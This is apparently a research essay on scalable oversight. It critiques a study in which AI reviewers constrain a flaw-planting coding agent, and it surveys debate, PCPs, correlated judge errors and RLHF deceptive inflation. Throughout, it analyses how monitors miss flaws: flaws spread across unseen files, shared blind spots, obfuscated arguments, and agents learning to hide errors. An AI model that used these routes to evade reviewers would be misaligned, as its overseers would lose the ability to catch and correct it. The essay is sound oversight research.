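CCO beat the coin flip in every row, but by at most 1.2 points. With 300 issues, a solve rate near 14% has a standard error of about 2 points, so gains this small could easily be chance. The six gains are also not independent of one another, because all the rows come from the same patches and scores.

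That standard error is probably too large, since CCO and the coin flip are tested on the same issues and often select the same patch. A paired comparison, which would count only the issues where the two methods' choices led to different test results, would be more precise. It requires results for each issue, which the published totals do not provide.

The coin flip has one unfair advantage, because the operator has to know that 55% of high-effort patches are flawed to set the coin, whereas CCO adapts without this information. But an operator who didn't know the figure could still do without reviewers by adjusting the coin after each outcome, with the same kind of rule that CCO uses for λ.

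Overman and Bayati conclude that weaker overseers "successfully constrain" a stronger, misaligned agent. The agent was constrained, but a safe baseline and accurate reports of past outcomes would have been enough to hold it to the target.

### The missing comparisons

CCO could select the medium-effort patch, which never had a planted flaw. Some of CCO's small gain over the coin flip may therefore come from selecting medium-effort patches rather than from spotting flaws.

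Always selecting the medium-effort patch might even have beaten CCO. The researchers tested all 900 patches but do not report how many medium-effort ones passed. These patches took 6.5 turns on average, exactly halfway between the averages for low and high effort. If their solve rate was also halfway between the other two, it was 20.5%, which is higher than CCO's at any target. This policy would also have selected no flawed patches. A real operator would not know in advance that medium-effort patches were safe, but good reviewers should have shown this by giving them scores close to the baseline's.

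Two other comparisons would also need no new model calls, because the researchers saved the scores:

- **AUROC.** There were 165 flawed and 135 clean high-effort patches. Comparing their scores would measure detection directly, without λ or the operator's reports.
- **Shuffled scores.** The researchers could replay CCO after shuffling the reviewers' scores between issues. This would keep the spread of the scores but break their connection to the patches. If CCO solved as many issues as before, the reviewers' judgement had contributed nothing.

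Measuring the effect of the limited view would require new reviews, because Overman and Bayati varied the number of reviewers but not the number of files. Testing reviewers with no files would show whether the four random files helped at all. Testing them with more files, or with the whole repository where it fits, would show how much the limited view hurt the reviews. Other researchers have run experiments of this kind on AI code reviewers.

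### Every planted flaw was in plain view

In a lay summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, Overman and Bayati describe the reviewers as "each seeing only part of the project". But each reviewer saw the whole patch, which is where the agent planted its flaws, and the four files supplied only background.

The paper lists eight kinds of planted flaw, including running text as program code, passing text to the operating system's command line, and error handlers that silently ignore security errors. A competent reviewer could suspect many of these from the added lines alone. Background would help the reviewer find out whether a suspicious line is really dangerous, but four files drawn at random will rarely provide enough of it. For example, a line that runs text as code is much worse if the text comes from a stranger on the internet than if it comes from the project's own settings file.

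In the find_orders example, by contrast, judging whether the patch was safe required information from a file the reviewer had not seen. The SWE-bench experiment has no planted flaws of that kind, so it does not test whether reviewers can handle risks in unseen files.

This also makes the reviewers' failures harder to interpret. If a reviewer gives a high score to a patch that visibly runs a user's text as code, the reviewer may have lacked the ability to recognise the flaw, and the missing files may have had little to do with it. The experiment restricted the reviewers' information, but the published results cannot show whether missing information or limited ability contributed more to their failures.

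### Separate reviews add noise

Each term in CCO's penalty compares a reviewer's score for a patch with the same reviewer's score for the baseline, but the two scores are matched only by reviewer number. Overman and Bayati made a separate call for every score and drew a new set of files each time, so the two scores will usually be based on different files.

Suppose a clean patch is exactly as good as the baseline, and every call scores either of them 6 or 8 with equal probability. Half of the pairs will match and half will differ by 2 points, so the expected penalty is

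10 × ½ × 0.2 = 1

If a flaw lowers every score by one point, the flawed patch gets 5 or 7. The four equally likely pairs of scores differ by 1, 3, 1 and 1 points, so the expected penalty is 1.5 points. Two-thirds of that penalty would be there without the flaw.

If CCO averaged each patch's ten scores before subtracting, much of this noise would cancel. The clean patch and the baseline would both average about 7, and the flawed patch about 6. CCO instead adds up absolute differences, so a score that is too high by chance raises the penalty just as one that is too low does. Adding reviewers still makes it easier to tell a typical penalty of 1.5 from one of 1, but both penalties include the noise.

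Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary between runs and found that a single score per email caught 28.5% of bad emails, while the average of three scores caught 73.2%. The false-positive rate was almost unchanged at 0.5%.

In CCO, noise doesn't affect the baseline's penalty, because the baseline's scores are compared with themselves. Noise therefore pushes the choice towards the baseline even when the other patches are clean, so CCO solves fewer issues. The theorem behind the guarantee assumes that every other patch has a penalty above zero, and noise can make this assumption easier to satisfy while making detection worse. Giving both calls in a pair the same four files would remove one source of noise without extra computation.

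### Catch rates in the earlier version

The best published evidence that reviewers detected flaws comes from the earlier version of the experiment, which used five specialised reviewers and no random files. Overman and Bayati report a catch rate (the share of flaws that CCO blocked) and a deferral rate (the share of all issues where CCO fell back on the baseline). They note that the flawed patch always had the highest utility, so the reviewers had to override a clear preference for it.

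Any reviewers, even random ones, can meet the 5% target once λ is high enough. The catch rate also follows largely from the target. About 30% of issues had a flawed patch, so if CCO selected one on exactly 5% of issues, it must have blocked 25 of every 30 flawed patches, or 83%.

The false-positive rate would be more informative. The researchers do not report it, but their figures imply a minimum. At the 5% target, CCO caught 78.7% of flaws and deferred on 66.5% of issues. Only 30% of issues had a planted flaw, so deferrals that caught flaws account for at most 0.3 × 78.7 = 23.6 points of the deferral rate. At least 42.9 points must come from the other 70% of issues, which means CCO deferred on at least 61% of the issues with no planted flaw.

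| Target | Flaws caught | Deferral rate, all issues | Minimum deferral rate, issues with no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 66% | 61% |
| 10% | 63% | 47% | 40% |
| 15% | 46% | 34% | 29% |
| 20% | 33% | 21% | 16% |

The catch rate is 17 to 24 points above the minimum false-positive rate in the last column, so the reviewers may be doing some real detection. If the false-positive rates were at that minimum, the four rows would give an AUROC of roughly 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The actual rates may be higher, because CCO could also pass over a clean top patch in favour of the second or third. But λ changed throughout each run, which adds noise to this measure of the reviewers' judgement, so the scores themselves may separate the patches better than the AUROC suggests.

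Even a good result here would not apply directly to the random-file reviewers. Unlike them, one of the five specialists had instructions to look for particular dangerous patterns, several of which match the kinds of flaw planted in the main experiment.

### Better reviewers and less caution

Overman and Bayati also argue from theory that reviewer quality matters. Their argument is based on the limit B/κ, the value of λ at which CCO rejects every harmful patch. Here κ, which they call the overseer margin, is the smallest penalty on any harmful patch.

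An appendix extends this result to reviewers who make mistakes. Let σ be the sum of the largest errors that each reviewer can make in a score. A patch's penalty depends on two scores from each reviewer, so errors can reduce the margin by at most 2σ, and a λ of

B / (κ − 2σ)

is enough, where κ is now the margin without errors. In the earlier example, where B was 0.9 and κ was 3, a λ of 0.3 was enough without errors. If each of ten reviewers can be wrong by one point out of 10, σ is 1 and λ may have to reach 0.9. If each can be wrong by a point and a half, 2σ equals the whole margin and the result no longer gives any limit.

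Reviewers can produce a large margin without detecting flaws well, because the margin depends only on the harmful patches. Reviewers who gave the baseline a 10 and everything else a 1 would have the largest possible margin, yet they could not tell a clean patch from a flawed one. Random scores also produce a large margin. Their typical penalty of 3.3 is the same as if ten careful reviewers had each scored a flawed patch 3.3 points below the baseline. To let more useful work through, reviewers have to penalize flawed patches more than clean ones, and the paper does not report penalties for either group.

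The researchers call the experiment a controlled measurement of how closely CCO follows its target, and say it cannot replace measurements of real misbehaviour after deployment. The agent planted flaws because it was told to, but an agent pursuing its own aims might choose flaws that its reviewers tend to miss. It might also hide a flaw in the low-effort patch, and then the baseline would no longer be safe and the guarantee would not apply.

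## Theory: what a partial view can and cannot catch

In the SWE-bench experiment, every planted flaw was in the patch. An agent that chose its own flaws could instead rely on code elsewhere to make a harmless-looking patch dangerous, as in the find_orders example. A reviewer given a few random files would then catch the flaw only if those files happened to include that code and the reviewer recognized the problem.

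### The chance of drawing the right file

Suppose a repository has N files, and m of them would reveal the flaw to a competent reader. A reviewer draws k files at random. There are C(N, k) possible draws, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. The draws that miss every revealing file come entirely from the other N − m files, so there are C(N − m, k) of those. The chance of drawing at least one revealing file is therefore

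1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

Take a repository of 1,000 files and a reviewer who draws four. If only one file reveals the flaw, the formula reduces to k/N, or 0.4%. Ten reviewers who draw separately all miss the file with probability 0.996¹⁰, or 96.1%, so at least one of them draws it 3.9% of the time. If 200 files reveal the flaw, one reviewer's chance is

1 − (800 × 799 × 798 × 797) / (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997) = 59%

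| Files that reveal the flaw | One reviewer draws one | At least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 33% |
| 50 | 19% | 87% |
| 200 | 59% | 99.99% |

Random samples work well for flaws that occur in many files and can be recognized from any one of them, such as a project's habit of pasting users' text into database commands in 200 places. They are poor at finding a single decisive file. To have an even chance of drawing it, one reviewer would need 500 files, or ten reviewers would need 67 each.

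One advantage of choosing files at random is that no file is a safer place to hide the flaw than any other. If reviewers always open the same four files, an agent that knows this can put the flaw in a different file and never be caught. But even when the choice is random, the agent can keep the flaw to one file, which holds the panel's chance of catching it at 3.9%.

A reviewer also has to recognise the flaw after drawing the file. If it would do so half the time, its chance of catching a one-file flaw is 0.4% × ½ = 0.2%, compared with 0.4% for a perfect reviewer. For flaws outside the patch, an experiment with random files therefore reveals almost nothing about the reviewer's ability, because the result depends much more on which files are drawn.

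### Flaws that need two files

Some flaws are invisible in any single file. Suppose one file contains a function that is safe as long as its callers have already cleaned the customer's text, and says so in a comment. Another file calls the function with text that nobody has cleaned. Each file looks reasonable alone. The chance that a reviewer draws both is

k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1)) = (4 × 3) / (1,000 × 999) = 0.0012%

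With ten reviewers, the chance that at least one of them holds both files is 0.012%, or about one in 8,300.

The panel as a whole holds both files more often than that, about 0.15% of the time, but usually one reviewer has the first file and another has the second. A single reviewer with 40 files would hold both 0.16% of the time and could compare them. Splitting the same reading among ten reviewers therefore loses more than 90% of the chances to catch this kind of flaw.

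Adding up scores, as Overman and Bayati's method does, cannot recover the information lost when each reviewer sees only part of the problem. If two reviewers each see half and find nothing wrong with it, both give good scores, and no formula can use those scores to detect a flaw that is visible only when the halves are seen together.

Pooling can also hide a problem that only one reviewer finds. If one of ten reviewers draws the decisive file and cuts its score by 6 points, the penalty rises by about 0.6. That is less than the average penalty of 1 that random variation alone gave a clean patch in the earlier example of noisy scores. A majority vote would be worse, since the nine uninformed reviewers would outvote the informed one.

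Pooling written findings works better. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a test of AI reviewers on real code changes, ran one model several times on the same change and then had a model merge the separate reviews into one report. The runs found partly different problems, and merging the reviews raised the F1 score, which combines the share of real problems that a review finds with the share of its reported problems that are real. A merging model could in principle connect two halves of a flaw, but only if both reviewers had reported their half.

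### Ten copies of one model

The figures for ten reviewers correctly treat the draws of files as independent, but the reviewers' judgements need not be. Suppose a model always recognises half of all kinds of flaw and never recognises the other half. One copy catches 50% of the flaws it sees. If ten copies saw the same flaws and erred independently, together they would catch 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, of them. But ten copies of this model still catch only 50%, because they all miss the same flaws.

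Shared blind spots matter most when all ten reviewers see the evidence, as they do when the flaw is in the patch. When only one file reveals the flaw, two reviewers will rarely both draw that file, so it hardly matters whether they would make the same mistake about it. Adding copies of a model therefore helps when reviewers lack information, because each copy sees new files, but it helps very little when the model lacks the ability to recognize the flaw.

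Different models share mistakes too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models on multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what chance would produce:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree 91% of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in each answer. Goel and colleagues grouped models by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

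They also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's written answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). Across nine judges, the tendency remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. These results are correlations from exam-style questions, and reviewing code may be different. But in both main versions of the SWE-bench experiment, the agent and its reviewers came from the same developer. Because the penalty compares two patches by the same agent, a general bias towards the agent's style would largely cancel out, but a blind spot that the reviewers share with the agent would not.

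How many independent reviewers is a panel worth? Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula from statistics. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ (rho), the panel carries as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Their main panel had five open models with two prompts each, and an average correlation of 0.21. Its ten judges were worth about 3.5. Two judges trained from the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. At that level, ten judges would be worth 2.2 to 2.4, and even an unlimited number would be worth less than three. (The formula describes how precisely a panel's average error is known. It does not predict how often a majority vote is right.)

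Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors reduce the accuracy of a majority vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 examples that 100 people had labelled. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 examples, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall in accuracy.

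Researchers disagree about whether mixing models from different developers helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make more correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among frontier models, with an average correlation of 0.42 across developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak models did make their panel's errors more independent. However, on one of the two datasets, a majority vote of three strong models was more accurate than the mixed panel's, because the added independence did not make up for the weak models' wrong votes.

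The evidence from reviewing tasks is also mixed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of planted errors, while one review by that model plus one by a different model found 56.7%. A small model as the second reviewer did no better than the same model reviewing twice, so the second model has to be good as well as different. *Adversarial Review* (2026) had reviewers comment on a program before its author revised it. The final program passed the tests 77% of the time with one reviewer and 75% with two, a difference within the noise.

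### Proofs that survive a spot check

A few random samples can be enough to check a very long document if its author writes it in a suitable form. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, a 1990s result in the theory of computation, applies to any problem whose solutions a computer can check in reasonable time. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the author can encode a solution so that reading three randomly chosen bits gives a meaningful check. A reader can repeat the check for more certainty.

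The encoding spreads every error across many positions. Suppose a correct proof is 1,000 bits long and a false version differs from it in one bit. Someone who compares four random positions finds the difference 0.4% of the time, just like a reviewer with four files. Suppose instead that each version is replaced with a table that has one entry for every possible group of positions. Each entry records whether its group contains an odd or even number of ones. The changed bit alters half of the entries, because half of all groups include it. Four random entries will reveal the difference 15 times in 16, or 94% of the time.

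This table would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, far too many to write down. Real PCPs use much shorter encodings, and the reader does not need a correct version for comparison. But they use the same principle of turning a proof with one error into a document with errors almost everywhere.

Ordinary code has no such redundancy. A programmer can put a security hole in one file and leave the other 999 unchanged. The theorem also needs an exact mathematical definition of a correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that it fails when correctness depends on a black box, which gives answers by a process nobody can write down. Human judgement is one example. A reviewer could use a PCP to check that a program meets a formal specification, but not that the specification captures what the users want.

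*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) recovers part of the result for human judgement. Suppose a conclusion rests on many human answers and stays the same even if a small fraction ε of them are wrong. To prove a false conclusion, an AI must then falsify more than that fraction, and roughly 1/ε random spot checks have a good chance of exposing it. For example, if the conclusion can survive errors in 1% of the answers, 100 random checks will find a false answer at least 63% of the time, and 300 will find one at least 95% of the time. The full protocol has further steps that stop the AI from changing its answers in response to the checker's selection.

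The same paper cites a proof that no efficient method of this kind works for every conclusion that depends on human answers. If one wrong answer can overturn the conclusion, the checker may have to examine every answer. For example, a single bad file makes the claim that a repository has no security holes false.

### An opponent who points to the flaw

In debate, a second AI tells the judge where to look. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate works as follows in its simplest form:

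1. One AI writes out every step of its argument.
2. A competing AI either accepts the argument or names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

In the find_orders example, the opponent would name the line that pastes the customer's text into the database command, so the judge would open the right file every time instead of 0.4% of the time. In this basic version, where human judgement is consistent, the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

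Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read. Suppose an AI claims to have carried out a computation made of s elementary operations, each with two inputs and one output. The judge reads the opponent's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the claimed output and two inputs of that operation. The total is

log₂ s + 3

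For a computation with a million operations, this is about 23 bits. The calculation assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, so the honest one always finds an error if there is one.

The doubly-efficient version does not need all-powerful debaters, but it makes other demands:

- The AI has to write out an argument so complete that careful people could have checked every step. For a patch, this would mean documenting how and why each piece of code works.
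- Both AIs have to predict human judgements accurately.
- The judge has to be right about the one step it checks. The theory allows for judgements that vary at random, but the number of judgements needed then grows with the square of how sensitive the conclusion is to them.
- The opponent has to want to win. Two AIs that cooperated against the judge could let any flaw through.

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AIs of equal ability, one of which is truthful. In theory, the doubly-efficient version does not need equal ability. Its honest debater can win against an opponent with unlimited computing power because every step is already written out. But the honest debater still has to recognise the bad step when it reads it, and if both debaters are copies of one model, it may share the blind spot that produced the flaw.

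Debate makes up for missing information much more directly than for missing ability, because a judge that lacks a file only needs to know which one to open. If the judge cannot understand the file, the debaters have to reduce the dispute to a step it can understand, and the theory assumes that they can.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out every step takes a lot of work, so in recursive debate the first AI only splits its claim into a few smaller claims. The opponent picks one to dispute, the first AI splits that one, and they continue until the claim is small enough for a person to judge. This works if the opponent can tell which smaller claim contains the error.

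*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a dishonest argument whose flaw the opposing AI can't find. The number x is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. The dishonest AI claims that x is prime. It splits the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both AIs know that at least one of these claims is false, but the opponent would have to factor x to know which. If it guesses, it will probably choose a range without a factor, and the judge will find nothing wrong.

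This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which also came up in earlier debate experiments. A software agent could use the same trick by splitting "this patch is safe" into hundreds of claims about separate parts of the program. If the program misbehaves in a way that neither AI can trace, the opponent knows that some claim is false but cannot tell which one, so the judge has to go back to checking parts at random.

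In prover-estimator debate, the first AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims, as before. The opposing AI, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true instead of having to find the flaw. The prover then chooses one of these claims and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it gains the size of the error, and if not, it loses that amount.

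Suppose there are four smaller claims, one is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true. Say the prover picks one and objects that 75% is too low. Three times in four the claim is true and the prover gains 0.25. One time in four it is false and the prover loses 0.75. Its average gain is

¾ × 0.25 − ¼ × 0.75 = 0

The prover does no better by objecting that 75% is too high. Honestly saying "one of these is wrong, but I don't know which" is now enough to keep the prover from gaining by an obfuscated argument. In the full protocol, the prover and estimator repeat this over several rounds, and a human judgement settles the last round.

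Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average winnings low without using vastly more computation than the prover. But the computation needed rises steeply with the number of smaller claims in each split. For q claims, it includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

An honest prover can win only if it knows whether its smaller claims are true and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, where ρ is not too large. (This ρ is unrelated to the correlation between judges.) The paper's example is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to eliminate that majority,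 so ρ is 4.

The claim that all 1,000 files in a repository are safe is far less stable. If each file has a chance ε of hiding a flaw, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 1,000ε, so ρ is 1,000. Repeatedly splitting the files in half does not solve this, because the uncertainty doubles at every level when the results are combined. The protocol takes less work than checking everything only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims in each split, and for "every part is safe" ρ equals that number.

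If an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are true. This keeps out bad patches but also rejects some good ones. The researchers suggest that a prover could make its case more stable with overlapping tests, so that the conclusion does not depend on any one of them. The overlap adds redundancy, as the encoding in a PCP does.

(An early version of the paper contained an error in its definition of stability, which undermined the main theorem. Three of the current co-authors found and fixed it.)

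### Training an agent on what the rater can see

If developers also use the overseer's judgements to train an agent, the agent can learn to exploit whatever the overseer does not see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of an AI's behaviour, a program learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the AI to score well on those predictions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the people see only part of the behaviour.

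In their model, the rater sees some evidence, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers whichever behaviour seems better on that belief. Standard RLHF then trains the agent to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the rater. Lang and colleagues prove that if the agent best at looking good is not also truly the best agent, it must do at least one of two things:

- **Deceptive inflation:** it makes the rater overestimate its work more than the truly best agent would, and so looks better.
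- **Overjustification:** it makes the rater underestimate its work less, but does worse work to achieve this.

The paper's main example is an agent that installs a graphics driver and then a toolkit called CUDA. The user sees only a log. Installing the driver earns 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with its error messages switched off, in which case a failure leaves no trace in the log. The user dislikes having errors hidden, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5.

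Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the log mentions only the driver, the user thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there (worth 1 point) or that it hid a failure (worth 1 − 6 = −5). On average, such a log looks worth −2. The agent's three options then compare as follows:

| Action after installing the driver | True average value | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
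| Install CUDA with errors visible | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors hidden | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3.0 | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The honest installation is actually the best, but hiding errors looks one point better to the user, so RLHF trains the agent to hide them. This happens even though the user already thinks there is a 50% chance that a log showing no errors hides a failure. With these numbers, RLHF would favor honesty only if the user put that chance above 5/6, or about 83%.

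A very suspicious user causes a different problem, called overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent's best choice is to stop, which is worth 1 point. If the user is 90% sure that a log without CUDA means a hidden failure, stopping looks worth 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4 to the user. An honest attempt is worth −2.5 and looks worth −2.5, so RLHF trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it is hiding nothing.

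The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, which is not true when a reviewer sees randomly chosen files. Random selection means the agent may be caught wherever it hides a flaw. If ten reviewers together have a 3.9% chance of drawing the revealing file and always recognise the flaw, hiding it is a net loss on average once the penalty is more than about 25 times the gain. Overman and Bayati did not train their agent on the reviewers' scores, so their experiment does not test whether an agent would learn to hide flaws from them.

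For this problem, missing information is a fairly good model of missing ability. The agent learns to hide errors because two different events look the same to the user. They would also look the same to a user who had the full log but could not understand it. Lang and colleagues note that a rater who lacks either information or ability may fail to notice an AI's lies. The two cases need different remedies, though, because showing the full log would help only a user who can understand it.

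Developers could instead try to correct for what the rater cannot see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had gone wrong, by giving the training program an exact description of the rater's beliefs. The agent then learned the best behaviour in three cases, though the researchers attributed one of these to luck. The method failed in the CUDA example in the table, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has switched off error messages. The program therefore cannot infer from the user's choices which of the two they would prefer. Even with unlimited feedback, it could wrongly infer that the user likes having error messages switched off.

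## Experiments that hide evidence from a judge

Overman and Bayati present their method as a complement to research on debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. Researchers have hidden evidence from judges since they first proposed debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) wanted to test debaters more capable than their judge, but AI systems at the time were worse than people at most tasks, so they gave the debaters information that the judge could not see. They describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

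### A few pixels of a digit

The judge was a small image classifier that recognised a handwritten digit from a few of the image's 784 pixels. Irving and colleagues trained one judge on random selections of six inked pixels and another on random selections of four. In each debate, two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. Each named its digit at the start, and they then took turns revealing one pixel at a time. They chose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them. The judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better.

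| Pixels shown | Accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy with pixels chosen by debaters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

The judge chose among ten digits when it saw random pixels, but between only two in a debate. To make up for this, the researchers ran a debate for each of the nine possible wrong digits, and the liar won the image if any of the nine lies succeeded. The liar had to name its digit in advance. When it was instead allowed to change its story during the debate, accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

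Showing a judge random pixels is the closest early parallel to showing a reviewer random files. A judge can recognise almost half of all digits from four random pixels because a digit's shape is spread over many pixels. In this respect, a digit is more like a flaw that 200 files would reveal than a security hole in a single file. Nobody selects files for Overman and Bayati's reviewers, but the debates show how much it helps when someone who has seen everything selects the evidence. Judges were 26 percentage points more accurate with four chosen pixels than with six random ones.

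The debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest debater could never prove that a spot was blank. The judge was especially easy to fool into reading a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, where the wrong digit needs ink that isn't there. A code reviewer has a similar problem with a missing security check, because no single file proves that the check is absent everywhere.

Both debaters also chose each move using a search program that tried out 10,000 continuations on the actual judge, an advantage that real debaters would lack.

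Irving and colleagues informally tried a version with people, in which the debaters argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They could say anything they liked, but each could reveal only one pixel. Lying was extremely difficult, because if the liar made a false claim about a pixel, the honest debater could reveal that pixel and win. Since both sides knew that a lie could be exposed, the judge learned a lot about the picture from claims that nobody had to prove.

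### Stories the judge has no time to read

The next experiments used the 5,000-word stories from the QuALITY reading test. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument came with one to three short quotations from the story. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers.

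The quotations improved workers' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. On the half of the questions with the most consistently tempting wrong answers, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and quotations, and 71.7% when they also saw the arguments. The pattern was the same on the other questions. In a follow-up survey, about a quarter of workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

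One possible reason is that the two writers never answered each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports a second experiment, in which professional writers added rebuttals. The judges were 16 of the best from a pilot, and they all saw the quotations and had up to five minutes for each judgement. They gave the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. These differences were not statistically significant.

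The judges in both experiments had limited time but could consult the story. They could search it for a name or phrase, or check a quotation in context. Debate did not improve on what they could already do on their own.

### Stories the judge never sees

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge saw none of the story except short extracts quoted by the debaters, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

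Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. They started with almost no idea which answer was right, giving the correct one a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. By the end of a debate, they had seen 3.5% of the story on average.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports three reasons Michael and colleagues gave for succeeding where Parrish and colleagues had not: their debates could run longer, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not read the story at all. Hiding the whole story also affects how to interpret a gain in accuracy, because a judge who would otherwise be guessing can benefit from almost any genuine quotation, while a judge with five minutes to search the story may have found the same passage anyway.

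Some of the judges' mistakes had little to do with hidden information. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly 25 wrong decisions in each format, many of which had more than one cause. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater had not made good use of the evidence. But in 38% of the debate errors, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater.

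When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 repeated quotations it had already used and was bad at deceiving judges. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Skilled human advisers fooled the judge in 40% of the consultancies where they argued for the wrong answer.

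By early 2024, AI debaters were good enough to help judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and use the most persuasive one. The judge read a transcript of at most 900 words, with the genuine quotations marked.

| What the judge had | AI judge correct | Human judges correct |
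|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | 89% |

(The 89% comes from the people who originally tested the QuALITY questions.) For the AI judge, debate made up most of what it lost by not having the story:

(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 62%

The AI judge became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was, because the adviser became relatively better at defending wrong answers.

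Khan and colleagues' best AI judge was GPT-4-Turbo, the same model as the debaters, so the experiment tests almost only the effect of the information gap. They list this as a limitation because stronger future models may also reason better than their overseers.

### Credit for passing on hidden evidence

If the unaided judge cannot see the story, any oversight method that passes on some of it will look good by comparison. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) call this the weak baseline problem in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. For example, pasting 20 random sentences from the story into the judge's instructions, which nobody would call oversight, would probably raise the judge's accuracy above 48%.

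Khan and colleagues' results suggest that quotations account for much of the gain. In debates with only quotations, only arguments, or both, their AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Parrish and colleagues' workers also did best with quotations and no arguments. Without genuine quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer can invent a different story.

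The debaters still contributed, because they had to find the quotations. The pixel experiment compares equal numbers of random and chosen pixels, so it separates the value of choosing evidence from the value of having more of it. An equivalent test with stories would compare the debaters' quotations with random extracts of the same length.

Measuring a method by the judge's accuracy also rewards blind trust. Kenton and colleagues found that an AI adviser that could choose which side to argue picked the correct answer on 88% of their hidden-article questions. A judge that always agreed with this adviser would be right 88% of the time without checking anything. The same judge would also believe everything a later, dishonest adviser told it.

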